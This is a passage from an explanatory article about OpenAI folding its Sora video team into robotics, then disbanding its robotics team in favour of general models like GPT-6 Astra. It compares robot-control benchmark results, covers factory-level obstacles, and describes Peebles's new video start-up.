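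Video is much easier to get than recordings from real robots, and a model that had already learned from video how objects behave might need far fewer of those recordings. Researchers could use such a model for planning. The robot's software would propose several movements, the model would predict the result of each, and the software would pick the one with the best result. Researchers could also let the software practise inside the predicted scenes, where it can't break anything.

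Sora wasn't ready for this. It generated a scene from a written description, while a robot needs to know what will follow from a particular movement. It needs a model that takes the current image, $x_t$, and a movement, $a_t$, and predicts the next image:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$$

To learn $f$, a model needs at least some recordings that include the movements, but training on ordinary video first reduces how much robot data it needs.

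Speed was another problem. Forbes estimated that each clip took 40 minutes of GPU time. At that rate, a robot comparing 100 possible movements would need about 67 hours of GPU time for a single decision. Shorter, blurrier clips would take less time, but would still be much too slow to control the robot's arm.

宋 (2026) writes in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that the robotics team's internal roadmap in early 2026 relied on distillation, in which researchers use a large model to train a small, fast one. A Sora-style video model would first learn how the physical world behaves, and the team would then distil that knowledge into the program that moves the robot.

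### Who stayed and who left

Peebles left on 17 April, nine days before the Sora app closed. In his farewell note he praised the freedom OpenAI had given his team, but the company had since cancelled the next video model, which left much less room for that kind of work. That may be why he left. He was setting up a video company by September, which makes this more likely.

Aditya Ramesh, who ran the world simulation organisation that included the Sora team, stayed at OpenAI. On 31 May, Sam Altman announced that "OpenAI Robotics" was hiring. *OpenAI官宣进军机器人赛道，短期内专注研发协助型机器人* (秦, 2026) reports that Altman described it as the new form of Ramesh's world simulation programme, which had made fast progress over the past year. Altman wanted robots that could help skilled workers build infrastructure, and eventually a personal robot for everyone. Ramesh still headed robotics in September, according to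 *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (Cross, 2026).

The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that Ramesh's programme absorbed the Sora team after the app shut down. It is unclear whether that detail came from Altman or from The Decoder itself. Ramesh was already in charge of the organisation around Sora before the closure, so "absorbed" may just mean that the team lost its separate identity, not that it became the robotics team.

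OpenAI also had robotics staff from outside the Sora team. It began rebuilding a robotics team in 2024, four years after closing its first one. That November it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware at Apple and Meta, to lead robotics and consumer devices. Work on the San Francisco laboratory began in February 2025, seven months before the release of Sora 2. Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, 宋 writes, and Ramesh may have taken over some of her staff.

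Altman's remark about the past year also suggests that part of Ramesh's organisation was working on robots while Peebles's group was still finishing Sora 2. OpenAI Robotics most likely brought together the hardware engineers, the data laboratory and Ramesh's researchers, some of whom had worked on Sora.

The Sora team had fewer than 50 members, and it is unknown how many of them moved to robotics. Some had built a social app, which is poor preparation for robotics, and several of the researchers had already worked on ChatGPT's image generator and could have returned to it. It is also unclear what happened to Rohan Sahai and Thomas Dimson, who had led the team with Peebles.

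### Why OpenAI disbanded the robotics team

In September the robotics team still seemed to be growing. Cross counted 27 open jobs, up from 11 in May. The best-paid, with a base salary of up to $500,000, was for an engineer to build the systems that handle robot training data. Altman hoped to show a humanoid robot in public in 2027.

OpenAI disbanded the team two months later. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported on 13 November that the robotics researchers had joined the main research team under Mark Chen. The applied robotics and hardware teams had moved to the larger Applied organisation, which reports to Greg Brockman. OpenAI confirmed the change to Fortune. That same week, Fortune found the company's reserved booth empty at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin.

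宋 says the team lasted 166 days, counting from Altman's hiring post. That figure makes events sound more abrupt than they were, because OpenAI had been rebuilding its robotics work for about two years.

OpenAI presented the reorganisation as a way to speed up robotics, and it didn't cancel the humanoid robot. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the research was continuing and that 15 robotics jobs were open (钟, 2026, *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*). Those were a small share of the more than 800 jobs OpenAI was advertising. In 2020, OpenAI had ended its robotics research to concentrate on language models, but this time the researchers could keep working on robots, though they lost their separate team.

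The outlook was worse for the research that had started with Sora. OpenAI told Fortune that its researchers began the year assuming that the best approach to robotics was to build on models such as Sora. It said it had since found that its general models could be applied directly to robots, and gave GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as an example. Guanya Shi, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the change as a sign that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

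If a language model can already decide how a robot should move, OpenAI has much less reason to train a video model first. 宋 writes that the company skipped that step. Chen's group may still do some world simulation research, but anyone proposing a large video model there would have to explain why the compute shouldn't go to the next GPT.

In the spring, Brockman had defended keeping image generation but not Sora, partly on the grounds that image generation shared the GPT architecture. Robotics was now moving onto the same models.

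Money may have mattered too. Shao points out that OpenAI was under pressure to control its costs, with a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter and a possible share listing in early 2027. In May, before Astra came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had considered turning robotics and consumer hardware into separate businesses that could raise their own money. He didn't go ahead, partly because their losses might still have counted in OpenAI's accounts, according to 凤凰网科技.

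But moving researchers to another team saves little money by itself. OpenAI would save more by giving them less compute, closing the data laboratory or cutting jobs, and it did not announce any of these in November. Its technical explanation therefore seems more convincing as the main reason, if general models are good at controlling robots.

### How well GPT-6 Astra controls robots

People started trying Astra on robots within days of its release. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an experiment by Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI. Simonian connected the model to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was very good.

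The best-known measurement comes from *Astranomy*, a study that Yang, Khetan and Zhang of Nvidia published on 14 October. They used RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 tasks in a detailed simulation, where a robot has to handle objects according to written instructions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) explains that the tasks test whether the robot can recognise things, understand how they relate to each other and carry out steps in the right order.

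Astra had no additional training for controlling the robot. In one version of the test it chose the robot's movements directly. In the other it worked as an agent through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, keeping a record of what it had done and checking whether each action had worked. 凤凰网科技 gives these success rates:

| What controlled the robot | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Best specialised robot model | 51.0% |
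| Astra, directly | 66.3% |
| Astra, as an agent | 74.8% |

Most news reports used the 74.8% figure, which shows Astra at its best. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a separate test on the same benchmark, in which Astra completed 57.1% of tasks with the standard budget and 69.2% with ten times as much. Astra's lead over the best specialised model in the Nvidia comparison depends heavily on the set-up, shrinking from about 24 percentage points to six with the standard budget.

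Other tests support OpenAI's claim that the situation changed during 2026. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 40 specialised models on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark. Astra came first overall, succeeding 22.5% of the time, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had good reason at the start of the year to think they would need something like Sora, since the language models they had then were probably close to useless for controlling robots.

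Progress continued after Astra. On 9 November, Anthropic published results from RoboDojo tests it ran itself, which 凤凰网科技 also reports. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for Astra. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, but such a large rise in one release supports OpenAI's bet on general models.

### From simulation to the factory

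The main objection is that a robot in a simulation has a much easier job than one in a factory. In the Nvidia study, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to respond when it controlled the robot directly. The simulator could pause for each response, but a conveyor belt keeps moving. If a task needed 20 decisions, the robot would stand still for more than six minutes.

Astra was also expensive. As an agent, it used about 30.9 million tokens for each successful attempt, at an estimated API cost of $36.40, which is more than most factories would pay to move one object. Prices for AI models tend to fall, so the high cost may be temporary, and the delay may shrink too.

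Astra struggles more with precision. According to Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded 4% of the time on RoboDojo's precision tasks, compared with 20.4% for GalaxeaVLA, a specialised model. GalaxeaVLA also did better on long tasks, with 32.3% against Astra's 8.3%. Astra came first overall because it did better on the other kinds of task, such as those that test generalisation.

Researchers at the robot company Galbot found the same weakness. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), they report that Astra could choose the right target and bring the robot into position for a specialised model to take over, but struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers around an object. They describe this as a gap between "useful task decisions and reliable physical control".

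Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, is enthusiastic about general models. In October he said his biggest mistake in more than ten years had been not believing in AI enough, and he showed a robot that used GPT-6 to paint and rinsed its own brush. But he said today's best models still tend to fail in the last few millimetres when plugging parts together.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, raised a different problem, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*. He said companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those particular places that general datasets can't reproduce. O'Shei adds that relying on a model in a distant data centre is a risk for a factory because the connection can be slow or fail.

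In an undated job advertisement, *Simulation Realism Engineer*, OpenAI's robotics team sought someone to close the gaps between simulated and real physics and sensors, which can make simulations misleading.

Google divides the work between two models. In a November trial at Mercedes-Benz factories, one model followed the production process and decided what to do next, while another, trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. The robot sorted metal brackets correctly 96% of the time, but this was a narrow task, and Google did not publish how often the robot broke down over longer periods.

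Nvidia also kept training specialised models after publishing the Astra results. Its GR00T 2 resembles the approach OpenAI had planned to build on Sora. It takes recent video, an instruction and the robot's current position, then gradually removes noise to predict the next stretch of video and the robot's movements together. The robot carries out those movements and the process repeats. GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks new to the robot. It reached 95% after five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes to record, and about half an hour of extra training on one graphics card.

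Nvidia is also using world models to create training scenes. Docca (2026) writes in *Practice Makes Precise* that GRAIL, one of the company's papers on this, was a finalist for the best paper award at CoRL, the conference where OpenAI's booth was empty.

OpenAI's reason for keeping the Sora researchers in March was good, and other companies are still getting results from similar ideas. But OpenAI had reason to choose differently because it was already spending enormous sums on general models. Any robotics ability that came with them cost almost nothing extra, while a new Sora would have needed its own training run. The choice could still turn out badly if robots continue to need specialised models for precise work. The 2027 demonstration of OpenAI's humanoid should be a better test than another simulated benchmark, especially if the robot has to work at normal speed.

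### Peebles's start-up and the talks over Sora

Peebles went back to making video models. In September, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that he and Katzenberg, a co-founder of the film studio DreamWorks, were starting a company that would train its own models and try to win over filmmakers. They were talking to investors. Sujay Jaswa, Katzenberg's partner at the investment firm WndrCo, was also involved.

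Katzenberg said that month that he planned to launch an animation studio that would use AI to make high-quality films and television. He told TheWrap that "more films will get made" if costs came down (Waxman, 2026, *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*). It isn't certain that the studio and the start-up with Peebles are the same business, but they could easily be, since a studio would be a first customer for the models.

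Filmmakers could probably afford the computing. Forbes estimated it at $1.30 per clip, so a director who threw away 49 of every 50 clips would spend about $65 for ten usable seconds, which is very little for professional animation. But the company would first need a good model, and OpenAI had decided that its own next video model cost too much to train.

Sora, which Peebles's team built, could give the start-up a head start. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks to give the start-up access to the model in return for equity. OpenAI no longer sold the model, having closed the Sora API in September.

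The talks had not yet produced a final agreement, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive Sora's weights. With the weights, the company could run Sora on chips it rented itself, train it further on film footage and use it as the basis for a new model. If OpenAI kept the weights and only let the start-up send requests, OpenAI would have to supply the chips, and it had closed Sora partly to free up chips.

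OpenAI's share would presumably depend on whether the deal included the weights or only permission to use the model, since the weights are worth far more. Sora 2 was also losing value during the negotiations, because it was a year old by then and Google and several Chinese companies had released better video models.
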